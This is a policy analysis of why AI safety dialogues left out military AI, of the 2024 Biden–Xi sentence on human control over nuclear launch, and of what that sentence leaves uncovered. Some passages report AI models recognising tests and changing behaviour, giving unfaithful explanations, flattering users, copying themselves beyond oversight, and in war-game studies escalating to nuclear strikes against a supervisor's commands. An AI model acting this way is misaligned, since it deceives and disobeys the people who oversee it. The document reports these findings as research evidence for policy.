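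In one example, a country that discovers a globally dangerous model may benefit from warning others so that they can protect themselves, but its methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of the model could be too sensitive to share. The 2026 document adds shared filters that remove bioweapon protocols and child abuse material from training data, since the filters are easy to pass on and no developer gains from keeping such content.

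The second edition also describes hardware that could confirm who is running what, where and at what scale, without revealing the model itself. It suggests that this could let "even state actors" prove they were keeping their commitments. Such hardware might one day support a military agreement, but only if the armed forces involved allowed it on their machines.

Many of the other research topics would apply to a weapon or a warning system with little change:

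- **Robustness.** Researchers test whether a system still works when it meets unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. A missile-warning model would meet both, since an enemy could use decoys and no country has data from a real nuclear attack on the scale it fears.
- **Interaction between systems.** The Singapore writers note that a self-driving car may be safe among human drivers and unsafe among other self-driving cars. Two navies' drones could have the same problem when they meet, even if each fleet had passed its own tests.
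- **Honest explanations.** Language models sometimes give reasons that don't reflect how they reached an answer. An officer who relied on a model's explanation of why it suspected an attack could be reassured by reasoning that had nothing to do with the result.
- **Flattery.** A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can learn to repeat their opinions. A planning tool with the same flaw might tell a general that his preferred strike would succeed.
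- **System safety.** Engineers check whether a whole organisation can withstand human error, insider threats and broken parts. The method has a long history in flight control and nuclear reactors, and NC3 has all three problems.
- **Interruptibility.** This is one of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents published with the 2026 edition. It resembles the line CISS drew between acceptable weapons and those that nobody can stop once they have started.

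The argument from mutual interest is weaker for these topics when the user is an army. Boeing loses little if Airbus learns how to prevent a crash, but if the United States told China how to make a drone's vision system resistant to decoys, China would have a better weapon. Kahl's proposal to exchange testing principles without code looks like an attempt to share what makes accidents less likely and withhold the rest.

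Better tests also can't settle whether a president should let a warning model order a launch, even if the model passes every one. Still, the scientists' findings are a good argument against allowing this. According to the 2026 edition, established methods can't provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, which makes the results harder to trust. The edition draws no conclusion about nuclear forces from these findings, but anyone writing a rule on nuclear launch could use them.

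### Scientists who do write about war

Many of the same people have discussed military AI outside the IDAIS and Singapore documents. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science* in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. The paper lists automated warfare among the harms that advanced AI could make easier. It covers military AI more in its account of the dangers than in its recommendations, which are mainly about safety research, regulators and the companies that build the most powerful models.

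In their 2025 declaration on preventing nuclear war, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts asked nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control over nuclear command. The Beijing red lines don't include this request, though the international call for AI red lines that September did cover nuclear launch. The laureates' declaration is weaker evidence of AI scientists' views, because its subject was nuclear war and most Nobel laureates don't work on AI.

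Another group of laureates met at the Vatican in July 2026. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), addresses AI and nuclear weapons together. The signatories listed on The Elders' website include two Nobel Peace Prize laureates, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege.

The laureates also took a darker view of nuclear history than the Beijing signatories, who credited Cold War coordination with helping to avert disaster. The laureates wrote that the world once had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons, and "we failed".

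These exceptions show that AI scientists have not ignored war. But when they negotiate a common text about AI safety, they seem to write rules and research plans aimed at developers and private attackers, and to cover military use only where a general rule happens to apply. An appeal published two weeks after the Vatican meeting had a similar emphasis. In the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, a statement from more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders follows the laureates' declaration. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control.

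## Why do the scientists' documents leave military AI out?

Neither IDAIS nor the Singapore writers appear to have published a reason for leaving military AI out. The closest thing to one is in *International AI safety dialogues*, where Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) suggested that organisers of such meetings avoid focusing on military applications such as cyberattacks or the detection of submarines. People often treat national security as zero-sum, with one country's gain being another's loss, so Guest, Aird and Heide feared that participants would start thinking about competition and lose sight of accidents that might hurt everyone.

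Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, and signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. So at least one person behind IDAIS had a written reason for avoiding the subject. This only suggests that the advice influenced IDAIS. The advice came out on 31 October 2023, the date IDAIS gives for its Oxford meeting, and nothing public shows that the organisers adopted it.

Most of the other explanations are inferences from what the scientists wrote and who they are.

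| Explanation | What it predicts | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists attend and military experts don't | People write about what they know, whichever meeting they are at | Inferred |
| Scientists study models, not armies | The texts cover how models behave and avoid rules for governments | Partly stated, as advice to keep the scope narrow |
| Secrecy | The texts omit only topics that could reveal something sensitive | Stated about unofficial AI talks in general |
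| The hosts' mandate | The topics change when the host changes | Inferred |
| Other forums deal with weapons | The same scientists campaign elsewhere, and omit any weapon that has its own forum | Partly stated |
| Governments must stay willing to take part | The texts avoid disputes between states and concentrate on shared enemies | Stated, as advice to organisers |

### Who attends

Forty-seven people signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements. More than half are AI researchers or run AI laboratories or companies. Most of the others are governance scholars, officials, think-tank staff or the organisers. IDAIS lists none of them with a military post.

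The best-known members of the Brookings–Tsinghua teams, by contrast, came from the military, the Pentagon, diplomacy, war-gaming and cybersecurity research. They have led the talks or spoken about them in public, so they may not be typical of the other participants.

Sun, from the Tsinghua team, has criticised this imbalance. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, though they gave no figures. They thought scientists would help "depoliticize" the discussion, and suggested joint research on algorithmic bias and deepfakes. If they are right, inviting more scientists to a security dialogue would leave less time to discuss weapons.

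Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They found too few technical experts in the UN, Track II and other international discussions that try to define autonomous weapons, and they think the definitions are worse as a result. One influential definition covers only weapons that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which excludes most of the weapons that armies already use. That definition resembles the last of the five characteristics in the Chinese definition that CISS follows.

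Who attends therefore seems to matter, but Fu Ying's record suggests that it isn't decisive. She wrote with Allen about limits on targets and the data that militaries use to train weapons, but the statements she signed at IDAIS mention neither. Her expertise was the same both times, so the subject of the meeting probably mattered more than her background. Organisers also invite people to suit the subject. Guest and colleagues wanted a dialogue about AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and advised inviting mainly people with a technical background in AI.

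### What the scientists study, and who hosts them

A computer scientist can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but whether an army may use the model is a political decision. This difference explains fairly well why the Singapore agendas and the International AI Safety Report leave military AI out, since both deal with research and evidence about general-purpose AI. It doesn't explain the omission from the IDAIS statements well, because their signatories wanted governments to register models, restrict access to markets and write a legal compact, which are also political decisions.

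Some important questions about military AI are also about how models behave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on pictures of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A subtler failure can occur when engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment that improves its test score may make it perform worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until it is used there. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and any of the computer scientists at IDAIS could explain it.

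*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls the field's neglect of military systems an "alarming gap". The concern extends to civilians because military and civilian engineers borrow safety standards from each other. If armies accept AI that older safety-engineering rules would have excluded, power companies and hospitals might eventually do the same.

The hosts may also have limited the agenda. The Beijing meeting focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Guest and colleagues report that the meeting's co-host, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, receives money from the central and city governments. The academy might have preferred not to discuss the People's Liberation Army.

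But the Oxford and Venice statements, which had different hosts, also lack a military rule. The Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting, had also helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so it evidently had no general objection to discussing weapons. There is no public record of what the hosts asked for, or of whether any participant proposed a military rule and lost the argument.

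### Secrecy, and software that recognises tanks

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify what Americans and Chinese could discuss about advanced AI without leaking sensitive information. They considered two risks. One is "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means revealing how capable a country's AI is when its government would rather keep that secret. A topic is usually low-risk if people can discuss it without sharing non-public information about technical details or capabilities.

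Guest and Williams also distinguished between two kinds of tests of dangerous models. Some look for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon. Others look for evasive capabilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. Testers often have to work to bring out everything a model can do, and a rival could use the same methods to get more out of its own offensive systems. It is harder to imagine a government using a model's ability to evade its operators as a weapon, so Guest and Williams considered tests for evasive capabilities safer to share.

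Bucknall and colleagues asked a similar question about joint technical research and found four risks:

- the research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere;
- it could help one rival more than the other;
- it could expose other national-security secrets;
- it could give a participant a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They compared four areas and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluation.

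Both pairs of criteria are easy to apply to weapons, though neither was designed for them. Suppose the United States and China agreed to test each other's software for recognising tanks in drone footage. Each would learn how accurate the other's software was and when it failed. If the American software failed in snow, Chinese commanders would know when to move their tanks. Guest and Williams warned about this kind of disclosure because a rival can target an AI system it knows is unreliable.

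The remaining results are nearly as bad. Advice on how to fix the failures would improve a weapon, and would help the country with the worse software most. The test images could reveal what a drone's camera can see. A tester with access to the software might alter it to ignore certain vehicles. Only the risk to the most advanced AI seems small, because the builders of general-purpose systems could learn little from a specialised image model.

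A written protocol along the lines Kahl suggested would work much better. Both militaries could promise to test targeting software in every kind of terrain where they plan to use it, and to repeat the tests after each update. Neither would have to share images, software or results.

Secrecy is a good reason to avoid joint military research, but not to avoid military rules. A rule that no AI may order a nuclear launch, for example, wouldn't reveal anything about either country's warning software. Guest and Williams included "red lines" among their lower-risk topics.

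Even technical help with weapons has sometimes been possible. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A modern targeting model would be much harder to discuss without revealing such facts.

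### The scientists who signed the 2015 letter

AI researchers had campaigned against autonomous weapons eight years before the first IDAIS meeting. On 28 July 2015, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Max Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that his Future of Life Institute helped to organise it. The institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) page now shows 34,378 signatures. Stop Killer Robots (2015), which campaigns for a ban, had earlier counted 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.

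They wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that a military AI arms race was "a bad idea". They wanted to prevent one with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

At least three signatories of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons later signed IDAIS statements. Russell helped to draft the letter, according to the press release on Robohub (2015), and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names him as a signatory. Hinton and Bengio appear in a copy of the signatory list on Ecohustler, a less authoritative source. Tegmark, whose institute helped to organise the letter, signed the Oxford statement. The full list is very long, so others may also have signed both the letter and an IDAIS statement.

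Some of these scientists also raised the issue with governments. Russell spoke at an April 2015 intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. Bengio and other company founders later signed a letter to the states in the UN weapons talks. The Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen reproduces the letter.

The best-known IDAIS signatories had other places to raise military AI, so its omission from IDAIS doesn't mean they were indifferent to it. Guest and colleagues argued generally that a narrow scope helps participants make progress and that other dialogues can take up other risks. But they didn't cite the 2015 letter or say that the UN was already dealing with military AI.

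The existence of other forums can't fully explain the omission. Biological and chemical weapons have their own treaties, yet the Beijing red lines cover both. The 2015 letter also concerns only weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", so relying on the campaign against autonomous weapons to cover military AI would leave out decision support entirely.

### Keeping governments willing to take part

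Guest and colleagues worried that outsiders would accuse participants in unofficial talks of helping an adversary, or that officials would think they were making foreign policy without permission. They based this warning on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear arms control in 1957. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash because it feared political attacks accusing it of dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues advised facilitators to keep the conversation on AI and away from wider relations between the countries.

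The London statement fits this explanation because it concentrates on non-state attackers, whom both governments want to stop. The Beijing red lines fit less well, because their rule on cyberattacks makes no exception for armed forces, and Guest and colleagues had given cyberattacks as an example of a military subject to avoid. Chinese officials still welcomed the red lines, according to the organisers. The general wording may have helped, because the signatories didn't accuse any army of planning such an attack.

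Pugwash is also an awkward precedent for leaving weapons out, because its scientists discussed the most sensitive weapons of their time. Guest and colleagues still considered it the most relevant model for AI safety dialogues, though they acknowledged that the participants never fully set aside their national loyalties. The conferences nevertheless let scientists keep talking when relations between their governments were at their worst.

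The best explanation for why the IDAIS statements leave out military AI seems to be that the organisers chose a narrow subject and wanted to avoid national rivalry. That choice of subject probably also determined who attended. However, the evidence for their motives is thin and relies heavily on advice that one of the organisers co-wrote.

### Is it wise to keep the two agendas apart?

Scientists have a good deal of cooperation to protect. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety papers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. The two governments have cooperated far less.

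Academics who want to work with someone in a rival country typically have to consider whether that person has military links. A joint paper on detecting deception in a chatbot might pass such a check, but one on recognising tanks probably wouldn't. If officials came to associate all AI safety research with weapons, the chatbot paper could become harder to publish too.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues share this fear but draw the opposite conclusion. They expect governments to restrict publications and researchers' travel as civilian AI becomes more useful to armies. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may restrict too much, to be safe. Researchers who stay away from military discussions would then have little influence over rules that affect their work.

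Civilian and military AI may also be impossible to keep separate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI companies have formed partnerships with defence contractors, so armies are likely to add general-purpose models to their existing tools. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to organise information for commanders and includes a connection to NC3. Scientists who study only civilian models may therefore be studying models that the military will soon use.

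Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, researchers observed nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

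These results don't show what would happen in a real war, because the models are now out of date and a simulated crisis is a poor guide to how officers in a headquarters would act. But the Shanghai signatories wanted developers to test for deception and disobedience, and it would be odd to leave out military settings, where these behaviors could start a war.

Fujimoto and Benz also argue that diplomats need the scientists' help with verification. Under a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can yet show as convincingly that an AI system is safe. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods are still immature. Both writers work at an American national laboratory and are asking for more of the kind of research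 such laboratories do, but their point about verification is sound.

Supporters of the narrow agenda can answer that none of this work has to happen at IDAIS. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still deciding what they want from the technology, and see confidence-building measures as more realistic for now. Other institutions can also bring the two communities together. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) and SIPRI ran a three-year project in which civilian AI experts and senior UN figures discussed how to overcome the divisions between them, although the subject was the misuse of civilian AI.

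This answer has a weakness, because separate forums work only if people carry findings between them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions about how to govern military AI. In *AI and war*, former European parliamentarian Marietje Schaake puts the responsibility on governments, urging them to widen their talks on AI safety to include military use. Scientists could then contribute what they know about failures without negotiating on behalf of armies.

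The case for keeping military AI separate is convincing for joint research but much less so for rules. American and Chinese scientists would gain little from testing each other's tank-recognition software, and could lose the cooperation they have. A sentence on nuclear launch would have carried less risk, because the Shanghai and London meetings came after the 2024 statement and the signatories could have repeated its principle without taking either country's side. The difficulty would have come when someone then proposed a similar sentence on autonomous weapons, which the two governments define differently.

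## What did Biden and Xi agree in November 2024?

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. This statement is one sentence in the accounts that the two governments published after the meeting. In a separate sentence on military AI in general, the White House wrote that the presidents had also called for careful thought about the risks and for both countries to develop such technology in a "prudent and responsible manner".

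The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. Most readers took it as a rule about AI because it appears in a paragraph about AI, just after a passage on AI safety and the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. Read literally, it would also rule out an automatic trigger that used no AI.

### What each government published

Beijing released several accounts. Han and Yang, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, gave the Chinese wording as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". These words end a long sentence about AI governance. The official English version is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xinhua's brief English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), is more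 explicit about AI, adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's summary, includes both the nuclear principle and the broader one on military AI. The ministry posted it about three and a half hours after the English version of its readout. Neither the Chinese readout nor its English version includes the sentence on military AI, so someone who compared only these with the American readout might conclude that Xi had accepted the nuclear principle and rejected the broader one.

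| Account | Nuclear launch | Military AI | Shared view on AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed the need" for human control | "prudent and responsible manner" | "address the risks of AI systems" |
| Chinese readout, from Han and Yang | 应维持 ("should maintain") human control | Absent | Absent |
| English version, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "stressed the need" for human control | Absent | Absent |
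| Spokesperson's overview, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "affirmed the need" for human control | "prudent and responsible attitude" | "deal with risks of AI systems" |

The spokesperson listed the military sentence among the "common understandings" from Lima, so the two governments don't seem to have disagreed about it. Of the two sentences, Beijing evidently thought only the nuclear one belonged in its main account. The choice between "affirmed" and "stressed" makes little difference.

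Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an agreement when he briefed reporters that day (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). If so, it is a very limited one. The governments released no signed text, and their accounts don't define human control or explain where a decision to use nuclear weapons begins and ends. Nor do they mention inspections or a penalty for breaking the promise. When a reporter asked for more detail, Sullivan said that the two countries needed to begin with basic principles and build from there. When another asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office two months later, would carry out the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not."

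### From an American recommendation to an allied pledge

The idea had been circulating in Washington since at least 2021. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended pressing Russia and China for the same commitment. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* presented the commitment as existing American policy, since any nuclear strike already required the President's explicit authorisation.

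The commissioners thought AI should be used in NC3 to help with early warning and to compare data from different sensors, which might eliminate some false alarms. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify a promise not to automate nuclear launch decisions, but they thought it could still make war less likely. They described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, though their reasoning better fits a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would be better off automating whatever the other did, so an unverifiable promise would be worthless. The commissioners expected each country to have less reason to build a risky system if it was confident that its rivals weren't building one. This matches a stag hunt, in which both countries do best if both hold back, and either would automate only because it feared the other might.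 A promise can help in that situation because a country that trusts its rival gains nothing by cheating.

The commissioners noted that, apart from any fear of a rival, a government might automate its launch orders because its leaders trusted machines more than people to carry them out. Promises from other countries wouldn't remove that motive.

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The pledge appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries described this as long-standing policy, and they too didn't mention AI. The word "informing" makes the pledge broader than the Lima sentence, as it does in the Nuclear Posture Review of the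 same year.

### The clause that disappeared

The United States next tried to interest a larger group of countries by presenting a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the draft's guidelines, the second of which repeats the allied pledge on nuclear weapons almost word for word.

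The United States had removed the nuclear clause by November, when it opened the declaration for endorsement. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) attributes the decision to consultations with allies, after which American officials concluded that the subject needed "much more discussion". The paper doesn't identify which allies objected or what they objected to. Britain and France had already accepted the same wording, so the doubts may have come from countries without their own nuclear weapons, though this is a guess.

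The final declaration has ten measures and applies to everything from weapons to payroll software. Among other things, governments should:

- have senior officials oversee the most consequential military uses of AI;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- train operators to recognise automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice without thinking;
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

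Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that none of this is legally binding. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. He and Jenks add that under the transparency measure, a country's own defence staff should be able to audit how engineers built a system, but foreign governments would have no right to do so. A country could therefore follow the declaration carefully and still give a rival very little evidence that it had.

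Fifty-eight states had endorsed the declaration by November 2024, according to Su and colleagues, but China had declined to sign. Outside experts had criticised the draft as too weak on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers.

### An appeal and a bad meeting

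The United States also asked China directly to commit to human control over nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had all made this commitment, and that a similar statement from China and Russia would be welcome. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he added, according to Fox News.

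*US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024) reports that China's defence ministry did not immediately respond. Beijing's priority was instead a treaty it had proposed in February, in which the largest nuclear powers would each promise not to use nuclear weapons first against the others. Such a treaty would have required a much larger change in American policy than a promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

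Twelve days after Dean's appeal, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), both sides said they were satisfied with the exchange, but they made no decisions and issued no joint statement. The Americans saw the talks as a way to manage competition and reduce the risk of conflict. The Chinese delegation wanted Washington to relax its limits on the transfer of advanced technology, including semiconductors. It also proposed joint AI research and development, which American officials were unlikely to accept because of the technology's military uses.

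Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". On the July 2026 Brookings podcast, he said the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. This is hard to reconcile with the China-US Focus report that representatives had spent months preparing. Perhaps they had agreed to meet without agreeing on the meeting's purpose. Hass didn't claim to have attended, but the two delegations' different aims support his account.

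The Geneva talks therefore did little publicly to prepare for the agreement in Lima. China-US Focus expected progress to remain limited, and warned a month after the talks that even parallel statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce. The presidents made such a statement five months later.

### Why China agreed in Lima

In September 2024, two months before Lima, China attended the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul but declined to endorse its non-binding Blueprint for Action, which contained a similar promise. More than 60 countries supported the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

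The fact that China did not sign the Blueprint does not establish that it refused to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, although the headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests it did. The Blueprint also covers international law, national strategies and many other aspects of military AI, and a government could have objected to any of them.

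A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its mind since Seoul. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. When pressed, he said only that the two countries now had an agreement they hadn't had when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Dawn reported that China's foreign ministry didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the nuclear statement.

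The different wording may be part of the explanation. The Seoul text repeats the allied pledge, including the phrase about actions that inform or execute a nuclear decision. If China were planning a warning network in which software identified incoming missiles and alerted the leadership automatically, its diplomats might worry that the Seoul wording required a human at a step where the engineers had planned none. The Lima sentence would allow such a network as long as a person still decided whether to fire. But the wording can't have been an enormous obstacle, since the United States accepted the longer version while planning to use more AI in NC3.

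The setting in Lima was probably also easier for China than the one in Seoul. In Seoul, China would have been one of dozens of countries endorsing a text that repeated Western language. In Lima, Xi and Biden made the statement jointly, at a meeting where Xi told Biden that the two countries should treat each other as equals. China had also been trying to give the United Nations a larger role in AI rules, partly to limit American influence over them. Agreeing to one sentence with Biden didn't require China to join an American-led group.

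Both presidents also had reasons to want a visible success. It was their last meeting before Trump took office, and Biden hoped to secure the progress he had made with Xi, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi said China was ready to work with the new administration. A promise that required no new spending and no inspections was an easy way to show that the relationship still worked.

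The shorter wording and the bilateral setting seem the most likely reasons, and the timing seems a smaller one. All three are inferences from what the governments published. They are also consistent with China's policy never having changed. Its leaders may always have intended to keep the decision for themselves but seen no advantage in saying so earlier.

### Did the unofficial dialogue help?

The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had reached the same principle by April 2024, seven months before the presidents. Some circumstantial evidence supports crediting them with the idea. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, would have known whom to brief. The dialogue could also have shown each government that the other side's experts found the principle acceptable. This would have been more useful in Beijing than in Washington, since American officials already supported it.

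The dates also allow for influence in the other direction. NSCAI published its recommendation in 2021, when the two teams' published principles still didn't mention nuclear weapons. By the time Brookings reported the teams' understanding on nuclear launch, the American government had made the pledge with its allies and tried to include it in the Political Declaration. The American participants may simply have brought their government's position to the dialogue. The dialogue would then have either persuaded the Chinese experts or shown that they already agreed.

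Agreement among the experts wasn't enough by itself, since China still stayed out of the Blueprint five months later. NSCAI had also been cautious about this kind of evidence, saying only that Chinese experts' active participation in Track II talks on military AI was "potentially signaling" a desire for official talks.

R. David Edelman, another participant, said on the Brookings podcast that a Track II dialogue can never claim better access than official talks, but he hoped it could contribute better ideas. He considered deniability one of the advantages of Track II dialogues, but it also makes their influence almost impossible to trace, because a diplomat who took a sentence from an unofficial meeting would have good reason not to mention where it came from.

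### A first for China, or a cheap promise?

Early coverage emphasised that the statement was new. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) noted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* that it was the first such declaration by the two countries, and MPR News reported that China had never made this statement before. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called it a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance.

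Sullivan was more restrained, telling reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control over nuclear weapons. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He presented the statement as a foundation for further work in both fields.

His answer also supports the argument that neither country had to give anything up to make the promise, if neither was about to let software make a launch decision. American officials had described human control as existing policy since well before the Lima meeting, and Beijing announced no change to its forces.

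But the promise was worth more from China than from the United States. Washington had already stated its position several times, whereas NSCAI had thought it unclear in 2021 whether Russia and China shared American concerns. Su and colleagues considered the statement useful because it affirmed China's position. It also gave American diplomats something to quote if Beijing seemed to be abandoning the principle. In the stag hunt that NSCAI's reasoning implies, even a statement that requires no sacrifice can help if it makes each country slightly less afraid of the other's plans. How much it helps depends on whether the other side believes it, and a single sentence without details gives suspicious military leaders little reassurance.

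Observers also disagreed about where the statement might lead. Writing for the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American network that favours restraint in foreign policy, one analyst called the emphasis on human control a "modest but significant entry point" for wider arms-control discussions. In Lima, Sullivan had described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, not arms control. He explained that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He also said that he wasn't predicting further steps, and that China would have to decide whether to take them.

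## What does human control over nuclear launch leave uncovered?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But by the time a leader decides whether to launch, sensors have reported an attack, officers have judged whether the report is real, and planners have drawn up possible responses. AI could influence all of that work even if a human makes the final decision.

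### Seven steps from a sensor to a launch

The table simplifies the process. In practice some steps overlap, and governments organise them differently.

| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter | Does the 2024 statement plainly cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars look for missiles | Software picks out a missile's heat or movement from the background | No |
| Data fusion | The warning network combines reports from different sensors | A model decides which signals come from the same object | No |
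| Attack assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real and how large it is | A model estimates the probability of an attack | No |
| Options | Planners prepare possible responses | A language model drafts or ranks them | No |
| Leader's decision | The leader orders a strike, waits or does nothing | Software gives the order in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | The command system authenticates the order and sends it to the forces | Software routes the message around damaged links | No |
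| Execution | Crews launch the weapons | Software adjusts targets or flight paths | No |

The step of drawing up options is easy to overlook. If a planning model lists four kinds of strike for a president but omits a call to the other side's leader, the president still decides, but from a worse list. The 2022 American, British and French pledge would probably cover this step and attack assessment, because it includes actions that inform the decision.

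Even the leader's decision isn't completely covered, because the 2024 statement doesn't specify when the human must decide. Suppose a president orders in peacetime that software should launch the country's missiles if a nuclear explosion destroys the capital. The government could claim that it had kept its promise, because a human had decided to use nuclear weapons on one condition. But no person would check whether the software was right about the explosion before it launched the missiles.

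In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026), who teaches international studies at Peking University, makes a similar point about the whole system, arguing that "controlling the button" is not the hardest problem. He expects armed forces to put AI at many points in large systems of people and machines, so governments will have to manage the whole system and not just a few AI tools. Leaders might then rely too heavily on advice from opaque algorithms or flawed data, and an enemy might use deepfakes or cyberattacks to corrupt the information they see.

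Errors can also pass from one step to the next. If sensing software mistakes sunlight on a cloud for a missile's exhaust, the fusion model receives a missile track, the assessment model receives a possible attack, and the planning model starts to prepare a response. The later programs could make the situation worse even if each of them works perfectly.

Qi is equally worried about AI outside NC3. Better reconnaissance and faster strikes could help the stronger country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, which would tempt it to strike first. The weaker country might then face a "use it or lose it" dilemma and launch early because it expects to lose its missiles if it waits. A strong enough suspicion that its missiles are vulnerable would be sufficient, even without proof. A human leader could have complete control over the launch and still order it sooner because of what the other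 side's AI might do.

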